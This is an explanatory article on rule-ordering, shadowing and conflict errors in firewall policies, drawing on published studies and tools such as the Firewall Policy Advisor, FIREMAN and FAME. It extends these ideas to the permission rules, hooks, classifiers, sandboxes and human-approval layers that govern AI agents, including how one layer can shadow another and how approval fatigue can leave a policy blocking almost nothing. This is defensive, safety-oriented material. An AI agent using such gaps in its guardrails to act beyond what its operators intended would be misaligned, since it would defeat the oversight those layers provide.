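# Rule ordering, shadowing and conflict errors in safety policies for AI agents

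## How a list of rules decides, and which lists govern an AI agent

A rule-ordering error occurs when two access rules match the same action, one allowing it and the other denying it, and the wrong one takes precedence. Each rule looks correct on its own. Researchers have studied such errors for more than twenty years in firewalls, the programs that filter network traffic. The same kind of rule list now controls AI agents. An agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it read files, run commands and call online services. The list determines which of those actions are allowed, which are blocked, and which need a person's approval. The errors discussed here are unintentional, and often the person writing the rules has written the right one but put it where it has no effect.

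### Rules, requests and policies

A rule has a match condition and a decision. The condition specifies which requests the rule covers ("any command that begins with `git`"), and the decision applies to all of them ("allow"). A request is whatever the system checks against its rules, such as a packet for a firewall, a file access for an operating system, or a proposed command for an agent.

Marmorstein and Kearns (2006), in *Firewall Analysis with Policy-Based Host Classification*, describe a firewall policy as a function $F$ from the set of all packets to two decisions, so that $F(p)$ is either ACCEPT or DROP for every packet $p$. The description suits any policy. With $R$ for the set of possible requests and $D$ for the set of decisions, a policy is a function

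$$F: R \to D.$$

A function gives exactly one answer for every request, including requests the author didn't anticipate. A list of rules alone doesn't, because some requests match no rule and others match several rules that disagree. A policy therefore consists of the rules, a default decision that applies when no rule matches, and a combining rule that determines the decision when several rules match.

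Defaults differ between systems. *pf.conf*, the manual for the OpenBSD operating system's packet filter, gives "pass" as the default. Amazon's cloud denies by default, and AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* distinguishes this default from a deny rule that somebody wrote. A matching allow rule overrides the default denial but never a written deny rule. If an operator (the person or organisation that deploys an agent and writes its rules) relies on the default to block a dangerous command, a colleague can unblock it by adding a broad allow rule that covers the command.

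### Five combining rules

Programmers use the program `git` to keep track of changes to their code. `git status` lists what has changed, `git commit` records it on the programmer's own machine, and `git push` sends it to a shared server. Suppose an operator wants an agent to use `git` freely but to leave pushing to a person, and writes two rules:

1. Allow every `git` command.
2. Deny `git push`.

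Under **first-match**, the engine (the program that applies the policy) reads down the list and stops at the first rule that matches, as the Linux firewall iptables does. `git push` matches line 1, so the engine allows the push without checking line 2. Under **deny-overrides**, the engine checks every rule, and a single matching deny overrides any number of matching allows, so line 2 blocks the push.

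Designers of agent systems have used both methods. *MetaPermit* (2026), a research system for controlling what agents may access, has an ordered list in which earlier rules win. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes an agent system that resolves its permission checks by deny-overrides, so a single denial blocks an action even if other rules approve it. An operator who moved the `git` pair from a deny-overrides system to one where earlier rules win, keeping the order, would lose the protection.

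Under **last-match**, the last matching rule in the list decides. OpenBSD's packet filter works this way, and its manual suggests starting the file with a rule that blocks everything, then adding exceptions below to override it. Under first-match, the opening rule would decide every packet and the exceptions would have no effect. In OpenBSD's filter, a rule marked `quick` is final if it matches, and the rules after it are skipped, so one file can combine last-match and first-match.

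With **numeric priority**, each rule has a number that sets its place in the order. Microsoft documents such a scheme for network traffic in its Azure cloud. Customers number their rules from 100 to 4096, and the engine checks the lowest number first and stops at the first match. This is still first-match, but the order depends on the numbers rather than on where the rules appear on the page, so someone reading from top to bottom may read them in the wrong order. Azure rejects two rules with the same number for the same direction of traffic, which prevents ties. Its default rules are numbered 65000 and above, so the engine checks them after all customer rules.

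Under **most-specific-wins**, the narrowest matching rule decides. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, 2022) specifies this method for robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner asks search-engine crawlers to stay away from certain pages. The rule with the longest matching path applies, an allow rule overrides a disallow rule of equal length, and crawlers may visit any page that no rule matches. In the `git` pair, this method blocks the push because "`git push`" is narrower than "every `git` command".

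The fate of `git push` under each method, with the two lines in either order:

| Combining rule | Allow line first | Deny line first |
|---|---|---|
| First-match | goes ahead | stops |
| Last-match | stops | goes ahead |
| Deny-overrides | stops | stops |
| Numeric priority | the rule with the lower number decides | the rule with the lower number decides |
| Most-specific-wins | stops | stops |

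Deny-overrides and most-specific-wins agree here only because the narrow rule is the deny. If one rule instead denied every `git` command and the other allowed `git status`, most-specific-wins would let the agent run `git status`, but deny-overrides would block it, because no allow rule, however narrow, can make an exception to a deny. AWS's *Evaluation logic* notes that the order of evaluation doesn't matter under deny-overrides. This helps policy authors, but the only exceptions they can write are denials.

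Choosing the more specific rule does not always work, because "narrower" is sometimes undefined. *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) describes a user named Lance. One rule denies Lance access to a folder, and another gives a group he belongs to access to a spreadsheet inside that folder. The first rule is narrower about the person and the second about the file. Windows applies the rule that is narrower about the file, whereas Reeder and colleagues would deny access. Either choice is defensible, and a policy author who has not read the manual cannot guess which one applies.

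### Conflict and shadowing

Two rules conflict when they can match the same request but give it different decisions. The two `git` rules, for example, conflict on every push. A conflict is not necessarily an error, because policy writers often keep policies short by writing a general rule and an exception that deliberately conflicts with it. Whether two rules conflict depends only on the rules themselves, not on their order.

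Shadowing depends on precedence as well. A shadowed rule never decides any request, because other rules that give a different decision take precedence wherever it matches. In the original order, under first-match, the deny on `git push` is shadowed: line 1 catches every push before line 2 can act. Swap the lines and the conflict is still there, but both rules now do some work, the deny on pushes and the allow on everything else. (A rule that precedence cuts off in the same way, but whose decision agrees with the rules above it, is merely redundant. Firewall researchers have sorted these cases into formal classes.)

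Marmorstein and Kearns show how a sensible administrator can create a shadowed rule. A firewall accepts SSH traffic, used for remote login, from anywhere to a group of internal machines. The organisation then sets up a wireless network that it does not trust, and the administrator adds a rule at the bottom of the list to drop SSH traffic from that network to those machines. The older rule at the top already accepts this traffic, so the new rule never takes effect and the wireless network can still reach the machines. The error is easy to spot in a list of three rules, but Marmorstein and Kearns point out that many firewalls have dozens or hundreds.

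Deny-overrides removes this trap because no allow rule can shadow a deny, but a deny rule can still shadow an allow. In a user study, Reeder and colleagues asked people to give a user named Jana access to a file. Jana belonged to one group that was allowed access and another that was denied it, and in Windows the denial takes precedence. Many participants added a rule allowing Jana by name and, seeing it in the list, believed they had finished. The group's deny rule shadowed the new rule, so Jana still had no access. *More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011) reports a study of 54 participants in which changing the method of resolving conflicts made a significant difference to accuracy in five of six tasks, by as much as 78%. So a good part of what looks like carelessness in policy authors comes from the combining rule they have to work with.

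### The layers an agent's action meets

A language model by itself only produces text. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, uses the word "harness" for the program that sends the model its input, reads the reply, carries out the requested actions, returns the results, and repeats until the work is done. A tool call is the model's request to run one tool with particular arguments, such as a command to execute or a file to read. Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision", and the harness decides whether to carry it out. An agent's policy therefore applies to tool calls as a firewall's policy applies to packets.

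Agent policies commonly have a third decision, "ask", which pauses the agent until a person answers. In *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents, the permission check takes the tool, its arguments, the current state of the running system and the policy in force, and returns "go ahead", "ask the person" or "refuse". This is the earlier function $F$ with more inputs and one more decision. Because the check depends on state, the same command can get a different answer later in the same session, which cannot happen with a packet filter without memory.

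Deny-overrides extends easily to three decisions if the strictest one wins, so that deny overrides ask and ask overrides allow. The software used in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of rules that users write for their own agents, follows this order and asks the user when no rule applies.

The permission rules are one layer of a guardrail stack, which is the whole set of layers that can stop or alter an agent's action. The table lists these layers in roughly the order they apply in Claude Code, a coding agent whose checks Anthropic documents step by step. Other products arrange them differently.

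| Layer | What happens there | Exact or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Text in the prompt or a project file influences which calls the model proposes | Judgement by the model |
| Hooks | The operator's own scripts inspect the call and can refuse it | Exact, if the script is ordinary code |
| Permission rules | The engine compares the call with deny, ask and allow patterns; a mode sets the baseline | Exact |
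| Classifier | A second model reviews the call | Judgement by a model |
| Human approval | A person reads the proposed action and answers | Judgement by a person |
| Sandbox | The operating system limits which files and networks a running command can reach | Exact |

Few calls go through every layer. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier mostly takes the place of the person, but Anthropic notes that even there the ordinary allow rules let most actions through before they reach the classifier. Broader allow rules therefore leave fewer actions for the classifier or the person to judge.

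Written instructions come first because they act before the agent makes any call, and they are the easiest layer to mistake for another. Anthropic states that instructions shape what its model attempts but do not change what Claude Code permits. An operator who writes "never push" in a project file is making a request of the model, whereas the harness applies a deny rule on `git push` regardless of what the model has understood.

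A single layer can also combine exact and judged parts. In the study of user-written policies, a language model labels each tool by the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and whether the effect reaches outside, and fixed rules then apply to the labels. *MetaPermit* similarly applies fixed rules to attributes that a model infers, such as whether the details of a bank transfer match what the user asked for. An analyst can work out exactly what such a policy does with every combination of labels. But the model may still label a given call wrongly, and a confident mistake leads to the wrong rule even when the rules are correctly ordered.

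The order of the layers is itself a combining rule, and a whole layer can be shadowed just as a single line can. Anthropic's developer toolkit lets developers supply a function that decides any tool call the earlier steps leave open. If a developer puts a check on file reads in that function but also lists the reading tool as pre-approved elsewhere, the approval comes first and the check does not run on the calls the approval covers. The toolkit can now print a warning about this, with a code that contains the word "SHADOWED".

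### Two ways to be wrong

An ordering error can allow something the author meant to forbid or block something the author meant to permit. Marmorstein and Kearns describe both outcomes for firewalls, as a breach of the network's security or an interruption of services that people need. For an agent, the first kind of error might allow a push that nobody approved, and the second might stop an overnight job at its first `git commit`.

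Wrongly blocked actions are easier to notice than wrongly allowed ones. People complain when their work is blocked, usually the same day, whereas a wrongly allowed action looks like the agent doing its job. Joshi reports, from a single observation, that approval requests for harmless actions push people towards the most permissive mode. If that is common, a policy that blocks too much can become one that blocks almost nothing within hours.

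Testing and formal verification can both check a policy before it goes into use. Testing runs chosen requests through the policy and compares the answers with the intended ones, while formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to cover all possible requests at once. For firewalls, Marmorstein and Kearns considered it infeasible to test every combination of source, destination and port by sending packets, which is a strong argument for formal verification. But a program that reads only the rules can report that two of them conflict without being able to report that a rule admits outside mail to machines that should never receive any, if no other rule contradicts it, because the file does not record what the author wanted. For both firewalls and agents, the question is which ordering errors verification or testing can find before deployment, and which depend on an intention, a label or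 a model's judgement that lies outside the rules.

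## The Firewall Policy Advisor and its classes of rule conflict

A widely used classification of rule conflicts comes from firewall research at DePaul University. In *Firewall policy advisor for anomaly discovery and rule editing* (2003), Al-Shaer and Hamed presented a program that helps administrators decide where in the list a new rule belongs. They extended it to networks with several firewalls in *Discovery of policy anomalies in distributed firewalls* (2004). Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues published fuller definitions and a small experiment with administrators in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (2005). Commercial products still use their terms. For example, the *Policy Anomalies* page in ManageEngine's firewall analyser documentation lists reports on shadow, correlation, generalization and redundancy anomalies.

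An anomaly in this sense is either two or more rules that can match the same packet, or a rule that can never match any packet crossing the firewall. Many anomalies are harmless, and some are deliberate.

### Five classes

These firewalls use first-match and deny by default. Each rule has five fields (the protocol, the source address and port, and the destination address and port) and a decision. A port is a number that identifies a service on a machine, such as 80 for web pages. Below, $M_i$ is the set of packets that rule $i$ matches, $d_i$ is its decision, and rule $i$ comes before rule $j$ in the list.

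**Shadowing** occurs when the earlier rule matches everything the later one does and decides differently:

$$M_j \subseteq M_i, \quad d_i \neq d_j.$$

1. Accept web traffic from anywhere to the server.
2. Deny web traffic from the lab to the server.

Al-Shaer and colleagues call this a critical error, because the second rule never takes effect.

**Generalization** is the same pair in the opposite order. The narrow rule comes first and the broad one follows:

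$$M_i \subset M_j, \quad d_i \neq d_j.$$

1. Deny web traffic from the lab to the server.
2. Accept web traffic from anywhere to the server.

This earns only a warning, since it is the usual way to write an exception.

**Correlation** occurs when two rules with different decisions overlap but neither contains the other:

$$M_i \cap M_j \neq \emptyset, \quad M_i \not\subseteq M_j, \quad M_j \not\subseteq M_i, \quad d_i \neq d_j.$$

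1. Deny web traffic from the lab to anywhere.
2. Accept web traffic from anywhere to the server.

Both rules match web traffic from the lab to the server. The firewall denies that traffic in this order but would accept it if the rules were swapped. Al-Shaer and colleagues again give a warning, because the pair implies a decision that neither rule states explicitly. Correlation is harder to judge than generalization. Swapping a rule and its exception would leave the exception with no effect, so a reader can guess which order the author wanted. Two correlated rules both have an effect in either order, so a reader can't tell from the list which order was intended.

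**Redundancy** involves rules that agree. A later rule is redundant if an earlier one already makes the same decision on all its packets:

$$M_j \subseteq M_i, \quad d_i = d_j.$$

1. Accept web traffic from anywhere to the server.
2. Accept web traffic from the lab to the server.

An earlier rule can also be redundant to a broader rule below it, but only if no rule between them matches any of the earlier rule's packets and applies a different action. Al-Shaer and colleagues classify redundancy as an error because each rule a firewall checks takes time.

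**Irrelevance** depends on the network as well as the rules. If $T$ is the set of packets that can pass through this firewall, rule $i$ is irrelevant when

$$M_i \cap T = \emptyset.$$

On a firewall between an office and the Internet, the second of these rules is irrelevant:

1. Accept web traffic from the office to the Internet.
2. Deny web traffic from the first floor of the office to the second.

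Traffic between the floors never reaches the firewall, so an administrator who relies on the rule to separate them has no protection. Al-Shaer and colleagues object to such a rule mainly because it wastes processing. They list irrelevance as an anomaly but don't call it an error or a warning.

The labels therefore do not rank anomalies by danger. Redundancy is an "error" even though deleting a redundant rule changes no decision, while correlation is only a "warning" even though a correlated pair in the wrong order can let in traffic that should be blocked. An AI agent's permission check takes very little time compared with the model's own work, so the time added by an extra rule hardly matters, and correlation deserves more attention than redundancy.

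### How the tool finds them

The Firewall Policy Advisor compares rules field by field. The comparison works only if two values are equal, one contains the other, or they don't overlap. Address patterns such as 140.192.37.\*, which covers every address that begins with those three numbers, always meet this condition, but port ranges can partly overlap. If one rule covers ports 1–100 and another covers 50–150, the tool first replaces the second rule with two, for ports 50–100 and 101–150. This doesn't change the policy's decisions, and each new range is entirely inside or outside 1–100.

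The tool then arranges the rules in a policy tree. The root represents the protocol and has a branch for each protocol in the rules. Each branch leads to a node for the source address, and the tree keeps branching on the remaining fields until it reaches a leaf that holds the decision. Each path from root to leaf represents one rule, and rules that start with the same values share the start of their path. A rule with a broad value also appears on the branches for the narrower values it contains, so its path coincides with those of the rules it overlaps.

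The tool updates the relation between two rules at each field as it follows their coinciding paths. For the correlated pair above, it compares the second rule with the first. The protocols are equal, so the rules match exactly so far. The second rule has a broader source, which makes it a superset at this point. Its destination is narrower, and a rule that is broader in one field and narrower in another can only be correlated. The ports don't change this relation and the decisions at the leaves differ, so the tool reports a correlation. If the rules did not overlap in one of the fields, no packet could match both, and the tool would have nothing to report.

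Al-Shaer and colleagues prove that any two rules have exactly one of five relations: they match exactly, one contains the other, they are correlated, or they are partially or completely disjoint. The list of possible cases is therefore complete for pairs of rules. The analysis is also fast, taking at most 240 milliseconds on a 400 MHz computer for policies of up to 90 rules. In *Policy Anomaly Reporting for Distributed Firewalls*, Çetin (2007) rebuilt the algorithms from the published descriptions. Both studies found that analysing several firewalls on one path takes about as long as analysing a single firewall with the same total number of rules.

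The tool's editor uses the same relations to place new rules, putting each one above any rule that contains it and below any rule it contains. In the earlier wireless-network example, this would have put the new drop rule above the old accept rule, where it would have taken effect. The tool warns about anomalies but leaves the correction to the administrator, who may have a good reason for an anomaly, such as blocking some traffic for a few days.

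### Firewalls in series

Traffic in a large organisation often crosses several firewalls, and a packet arrives only if every firewall accepts it. Each firewall may use first-match internally, but the series works like deny-overrides. Two policies that have no anomalies on their own can still conflict when their firewalls are placed in series.

Al-Shaer and colleagues call the firewall nearest the source "upstream" and the one nearest the destination "downstream". Shadowing between firewalls occurs when the upstream firewall blocks traffic that the downstream one accepts. If the upstream firewall denies file transfers from a branch office to a server, and the server's own firewall accepts them, the transfers fail. A server administrator who checks only the server's firewall will find a correct accept rule and no sign of the problem.

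The reverse case is spurious traffic, which the upstream firewall lets through and the downstream one denies. It still crosses the part of the network between the two firewalls, where it uses capacity and makes it easier for an attacker to overload the network.

Two accept rules can also interfere. Çetin gives an example in which the upstream firewall accepts web traffic from a whole organisation to one small network, while the downstream firewall accepts it from a single machine to a larger network that contains the small one. Only traffic from that machine to the small network gets through, although neither administrator wrote such a rule. Al-Shaer and colleagues count 24 combinations of relation and decision for a pair of rules on two firewalls, and class 15 as anomalies. Eight of the other nine involve rules that match no packets in common. The only overlapping pair they accept as normal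 is two identical accept rules.

That strict standard counts deliberate backups as faults. If both firewalls deny the same traffic, the downstream denial is redundant. Alfaro, Cuppens and Cuppens-Boulahia (2008), in *Aggregating and Deploying Network Access Control Policies*, acknowledge that administrators sometimes add such a rule on purpose, to make sure forbidden traffic does not arrive. They would still report it, because if the second denial ever stops a packet, the first firewall must have failed. Similarly, in an agent's guardrail stack, a sandbox that blocks what a deny rule already blocks looks redundant, but it provides protection if the deny rule contains a mistake.

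### Twelve administrators

Al-Shaer and colleagues measured how common anomalies are by asking 12 network administrators with different levels of experience to write firewall rules from written security requirements. One exercise had a single firewall and the other had a network of three. The researchers ran the Advisor on the rules and divided the number of anomalies by the number of rules.

| Experience | One firewall (40 rules on average) | Three firewalls (90 rules on average) |
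|---|---|---|
| Expert | about 8% | about 18% |
| Intermediate | about 13% | about 26% |
| Beginner | about 27% | about 39% |

The 8% rate for an expert with one firewall is about three anomalies in 40 rules, and the 39% rate for a beginner with three firewalls is about 35 in 90.

The three groups averaged only four people each, so one person could change a group's average a lot. For example, three experts with perfect policies and a fourth with 13 anomalies in 40 rules would average 8%. The experiment shows that experienced administrators can make these mistakes in quite short policies, but it is weak evidence for any particular rate or for a real gap between 8% and 13%. The groups ranked in the same order in both exercises, but the same 12 people did both. The rise from one firewall to three is also hard to interpret, because the second exercise added the anomalies that can occur between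 firewalls.

The percentages also do not measure the rate of security failures. They include redundant rules, which change no decision, and Al-Shaer and colleagues report high proportions of redundant and spurious rules at every level of experience. The percentages leave out some serious mistakes, because the tool compared the administrators' rules only with each other and not with the written requirements they had to follow. A policy that omitted a requirement could have scored zero.

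### Rules that several others cover together

The Advisor compares rules in pairs, and this can hide a rule that has no effect. Cuppens, Cuppens-Boulahia and García-Alfaro (2019), in *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components*, a paper they first presented in 2005, give an example with numbered source addresses:

1. Accept traffic from sources 10–50.
2. Accept traffic from sources 40–90.
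3. Deny traffic from sources 30–80.

Neither accept rule covers all of the third rule, but together they do, so the third rule never denies anything. Cuppens and colleagues argue that the Advisor would miss this. The Advisor's step for splitting overlapping ranges partly addresses their objection, since it could cut the third rule into 30–50 and 51–80, and each piece would lie inside one earlier range. Alfaro and colleagues reply that the Advisor's designers gave no specific algorithm for this step.

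Even a perfect splitting step would fail on a simpler policy:

1. Accept traffic to ports 1–100.
2. Accept traffic to ports 101–200.
3. Deny traffic to ports 1–200.

Here no two ranges partly overlap, so there is nothing to split. In a pairwise comparison, rule 3 is a generalization of both rule 1 and rule 2, so the tool would issue two mild warnings about a general rule with exceptions. But rules 1 and 2 together cover everything rule 3 matches, so rule 3 has no effect. An operator could easily write the same kind of policy for an agent by allowing access to each folder in a project, one at a time, and then denying access to the project.

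Cuppens and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the definition. For them a rule is shadowed if "another rule, or combination of rules" above it matches all its packets:

$$M_j \subseteq M_1 \cup M_2 \cup \dots \cup M_{j-1}.$$

Their program checks this by working down the list and subtracting from each rule the packets that earlier rules match. In the example with source addresses, subtracting 10–50 from 30–80 leaves 51–80, and subtracting 40–90 from that leaves nothing, so the program reports rule 3 as shadowed. A logic solver can also test the same condition as a formula.

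This definition ignores the decisions of the covering rules, which sometimes disagree. In another of their examples, a rule denies traffic from sources 15–45 to a few destinations. An earlier deny rule covers sources up to 30, and an earlier accept rule covers the rest. About half of the later rule harmlessly repeats the earlier denial, but the rest of the traffic it is meant to deny has already been accepted. The rule is neither "shadowed" nor "redundant" in the Advisor's sense, so a tool that looked for only those two classes could miss it.

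Subtraction leaves a set of rules that no longer overlap, so their order stops mattering. But taking one rule out of the middle of another can leave several pieces, and later subtractions can break these up further. With $n$ rules of $p$ fields each, the worst case is

$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{n-1} = \frac{p^n - 1}{p - 1}$$

rules, which is more than two million for ten rules with five fields. Cuppens and colleagues stayed far below this in their experiments, which used simulated policies. They explain that in practice only the source and destination addresses overlap much, and that most overlaps are simple exceptions.

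### Segments and automatic repair

Hu, Ahn and Kulkarni (2012), in *Detecting and Resolving Firewall Policy Anomalies*, describe FAME, a program that groups packets instead of rules. It sorts all the packets that the rules cover into segments, so that all packets in a segment match the same rules. It adds the rules one at a time and splits a segment wherever a new rule covers only part of it. A segment is in conflict if its rules include both an allow and a deny. Under first-match, the highest rule in a segment decides whether its packets are allowed or denied, so a rule that is highest in no segment has no effect, even if it takes several higher rules together to cover it.

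FAME displays the result as a grid of rules against segments, which shows an administrator every rule involved in a conflict. Hu and colleagues note that FIREMAN, an earlier tool that compares each rule with everything above it, cannot identify every rule in a conflict. On real policies, mostly from campus networks, FAME found that 6.5% of rules were redundant on average, whereas comparing rules in pairs found 3.8%.

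FAME also proposes repairs. It first assigns each conflicting segment a decision to accept or deny its packets. A vulnerability scanner checks the machines those packets could reach, and FAME combines the severity of any weaknesses with the importance of the service into a risk score. In the experiments, segments scoring above 8 out of 10 were denied and those scoring below 2 were accepted. For scores in between, the administrator chooses a principle, such as preferring the newest rule, the most specific rule or the rule whose author has the most authority.

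The program then looks for an order of the rules that gives as many segments as possible their assigned decision. Sometimes no order satisfies them all. Hu and colleagues show a case with four rules in which moving the last rule above the first corrects one segment but gives another the wrong decision. For small groups of conflicting rules the program tries every order, but one policy had a group of 18, which can be arranged in about 6.4 quadrillion ways. For large groups it moves one rule at a time to the position that helps most, so the result may not be the best.

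After reordering, 92% of conflicts had the assigned decision, compared with 63% under the original order. These percentages measure how well FAME meets targets it partly set itself. A low risk score means that accepting the traffic would probably do little damage, but somebody may have denied it for a reason that no vulnerability scanner can detect, such as a contract or a privacy rule. FAME would then move an allow rule above a correct deny rule and count the conflict as resolved.

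## Audits of working firewalls

Researchers who audited firewalls in everyday use during the 2000s counted different things as errors. Avishai Wool, of Tel Aviv University, checked whether firewalls let through traffic that security guidelines warn against. Lihua Yuan and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, made a similar check but also looked for rules that contradict each other. The two checks can give different results for the same firewall. A rule list full of contradictions may do exactly what its author wanted, and dangerous traffic may get through even when no rules conflict.

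### Wool's surveys

Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 Check Point firewall rule sets from 2000 and 2001. An external auditor can't tell from a rule set which machines are web servers and which are desktops, or what traffic the company wants. Wool took that auditor's position and therefore checked for 12 kinds of error that breach well-established practice. Almost 80% of the firewalls both let any service in from outside and allowed access to the firewall itself over insecure connections. Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and only one firewall had as few as one error.

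Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the survey with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005. Of these, 54 came from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's PIX firewalls. The new list had 36 errors, all of which could occur on either make. Some of the most frequent or most serious were:

| What the firewall allowed | Share of firewalls |
|---|---|
| Outgoing email from more than 256 addresses | over 80% |
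| Outgoing peer-to-peer file sharing | over 60% |
| Any service to any destination, in a single rule | over 60% |
| Incoming email, file transfers or name lookups to more than 256 addresses | over 45% for each |
| Incoming Windows file and printer sharing | 42% |

The threshold of 256 addresses compensates for not knowing which machines are servers. Companies need to receive email, but few have more than 256 mail servers, so a rule that lets email reach more machines than that is probably too broad. The threshold can also flag acceptable rules. In *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), the technical report behind the article, Wool concedes that sending email from so many addresses may be appropriate for a small company.

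Wool also tested whether complicated rule sets contain more errors. The two makes are hard to compare, because a Check Point firewall has one list for all its interfaces (its connections to different networks), while a PIX has a separate list for each. Wool's measure of firewall complexity, $FC$, therefore multiplies a Check Point firewall's rules by its interfaces. It then adds the number of named objects, such as machines and groups of addresses, that the administrator has defined for use in rules:

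$$FC = (\text{rules} \times \text{interfaces}) + \text{objects}.$$

For a PIX, $FC$ is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50, which discounts standard lines that have little to do with filtering. Across both makes, the number of errors roughly followed

$$\text{errors} \approx 8 \log_{10}(FC) - 10,$$

which gives 14 errors at an $FC$ of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. For example, a Check Point firewall with the median number of rules (79), interfaces (4) and objects (572) would have an $FC$ of 888, and the formula predicts 13.6 errors. The actual median for Check Point firewalls was 14. The formula is only a rough guide to any single firewall, however. At an $FC$ of 1,000, the lines that Wool draws one standard deviation above and below the fit are at about 21 and 8 errors.

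Wool concludes that small rule sets are safer, and recommends giving a new part of a network its own firewall instead of connecting it to the main one. The formula gives this advice little support. Raising $FC$ from 1,000 to 1,100 adds about 0.3 errors, whereas a new firewall with an $FC$ of 100 would have about six. Those six would expose only the new part of the network, however. A longer list also has more chances to contain at least one bad rule of each type, even if its author takes just as much care over each rule.

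Newer software helped only in the first survey. Check Point had made some default settings safer, and firewalls running the newer versions averaged 7.17 errors, compared with 9.63 for older versions. But companies that upgraded an existing firewall kept its old settings. In the second survey, where all 36 errors came from rules that administrators had written, newer versions made no significant difference.

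These percentages may overstate how badly firewalls were configured in general. The rule sets in the second survey came from organisations using the AlgoSec Firewall Analyzer, an auditing product, and Wool is a co-founder and the chief technology officer of AlgoSec. Some of these organisations bought it because they felt their rules had become too complex to manage, and Wool acknowledges that the sample may lean towards badly configured firewalls.

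None of the 36 errors is a shadowed rule. Suppose an administrator wrote a rule to block Windows file sharing but placed it too low in the list to take effect. The survey would count the file sharing as an error but would not record that the administrator had tried to block it. Conversely, some of Wool's errors come from rules in a sensible order. One is allowing inbound traffic on more than 2,000 ports, which Wool notes is usually caused by a rule permitting all ports, with a few rules above it that deny particular ones. The Firewall Policy Advisor would classify this as a general rule with exceptions and give only a warning.

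### FIREMAN and binary decision diagrams

*FIREMAN* (Yuan, Mai and colleagues, 2006) describes a program that checks for both guideline breaches and contradictions. It compares each rule with the combined effect of all the rules above it, so it has to store and compare enormous sets of packets. A firewall rule usually checks two addresses, two ports and a protocol, which together take up 104 bits and allow about $2 \times 10^{31}$ combinations.

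FIREMAN stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that branches on one bit at a time. For example, the diagram for all addresses that begin with 128, or 10000000 in binary, starts at the first bit. If that bit is 0, the address is not in the set. If it is 1, the path continues to the second bit, which must be 0, and so on through the eighth. An address with the right value for all eight bits is in the set, whatever its other 24 bits are, so eight branching points are enough to describe almost 17 million addresses.

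Combining sets can make the diagram smaller. Addresses that begin with 192 (11000000) differ from those that begin with 128 only in the second bit, so a diagram for both groups can leave that bit out and needs only seven branching points. If the bits always come in the same order, equal sets have identical diagrams, and a program can quickly check whether two sets are equal or one contains the other.

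*Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (2026) explains that this method can detect all the classic firewall anomalies because addresses and ports have a finite number of values. An AI agent's shell command can be any length, so the method does not carry over directly to rules about commands.

FIREMAN reads down the list once and keeps track of three sets: the packets accepted so far ($A$), the packets denied so far ($D$) and the packets still undecided ($R$). At the start, every packet is in $R$. If the next rule accepts the packets in a set $P$, the program moves the undecided ones among them into $A$:

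$$A \leftarrow A \cup (R \cap P), \qquad R \leftarrow R \setminus P.$$

For a deny rule, it moves them into $D$ instead.

Before each update, FIREMAN compares $P$ with the three sets. If all of $P$ is undecided, the rule overlaps no earlier rule. If only part is undecided, the rule has some effect but also overlaps earlier rules. If none is undecided, the rule has no effect. A deny rule with no effect is shadowed if all its packets are in $A$ and redundant if they are all in $D$. If some are in each, FIREMAN reports both a redundancy and a correlation.

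This finds rules that several others cover together. In the previous section's example, two rules together accepted ports 1–200, and a third denied them all. After the second rule, $A$ contains all 200 ports, so FIREMAN reports the third rule as shadowed. But $A$ does not record which rule accepted each packet, which helps explain why Hu and colleagues found that FIREMAN could not identify every rule in a conflict.

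The time FIREMAN takes to check a list grows in proportion to the number of rules, whereas the time needed to compare every pair of rules grows with the square of that number. FIREMAN checked a list of 800 rules in less than three seconds.

FIREMAN also covers networks where traffic can take several routes through different firewalls. Routes change when a connection fails or becomes busy, so a packet that one firewall blocks today may get through another tomorrow. Testing with real packets could easily miss this, because testers would have to change the network's routing to try each route. FIREMAN calculates which packets can arrive by any possible route and reports routes that give different results.

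### What FIREMAN found

Companies rarely share their firewall rules, and Yuan and colleagues obtained only three configurations.

| Firewall | Rules | Policy violations | Inconsistencies | Inefficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco PIX, company network | 249 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| OpenBSD, university campus | 94 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco PIX, another company | 36 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The 16 inconsistencies were eight correlations and eight generalizations, and none was a shadowed rule. All came from nine rules about ICMP, the protocol used to test whether a machine is reachable (a "ping"). The first four rules accept all ICMP traffic to four particular machines. The next four deny pings and traceroute, a similar test, to the two networks that contain those machines. The last rule accepts all other ICMP traffic. The first four rules cover fewer destinations than the denials but more types of message,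 which makes them correlated. Together, the nine rules let people ping the four machines but not their neighbours, which is a reasonable policy. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the rules probably contain no mistake.

To find policy violations, FIREMAN calculated which packets could reach the protected network and reported any that were on a blacklist of traffic that networks should not accept. The blacklist covered most of the 12 errors from Wool's first survey and a public list of "bogon" addresses, which are unassigned or reserved for special uses such as private networks. Attackers often use these addresses.

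On the campus firewall, the administrator had written a comment about wanting to deny all unroutable packets, meaning those with addresses that should never appear on the public Internet. The rules denied three ranges of private addresses, but other rules accepted name lookups and clock-setting traffic from any address, including unassigned ones. FIREMAN reported no inconsistencies among the rules. The mistake was a missing rule, which the program found only because the blacklist contained the missing addresses. The comment is evidence that the administrator would have considered this a mistake, but the firewall ignores comments.

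Yuan and colleagues prove that, under their own definitions of a misconfiguration, FIREMAN finds every misconfiguration and reports no false ones. It gives only warnings for correlations and generalizations, because it has no information about what the administrator intended. They call this the "intention gap" and leave the decision to the administrator, "who surely knows his/her own intention". But an administrator may not know the intention behind every rule in a list that several people have edited over many years. TechIntelPro's *FireMon Insights Reveals 60% of Enterprise Firewalls Fail Compliance* (2025) reports figures from FireMon, a company that sells firewall-management software. In its data, 30% of rules were inactive, and 62.6% had no owner or documentation.

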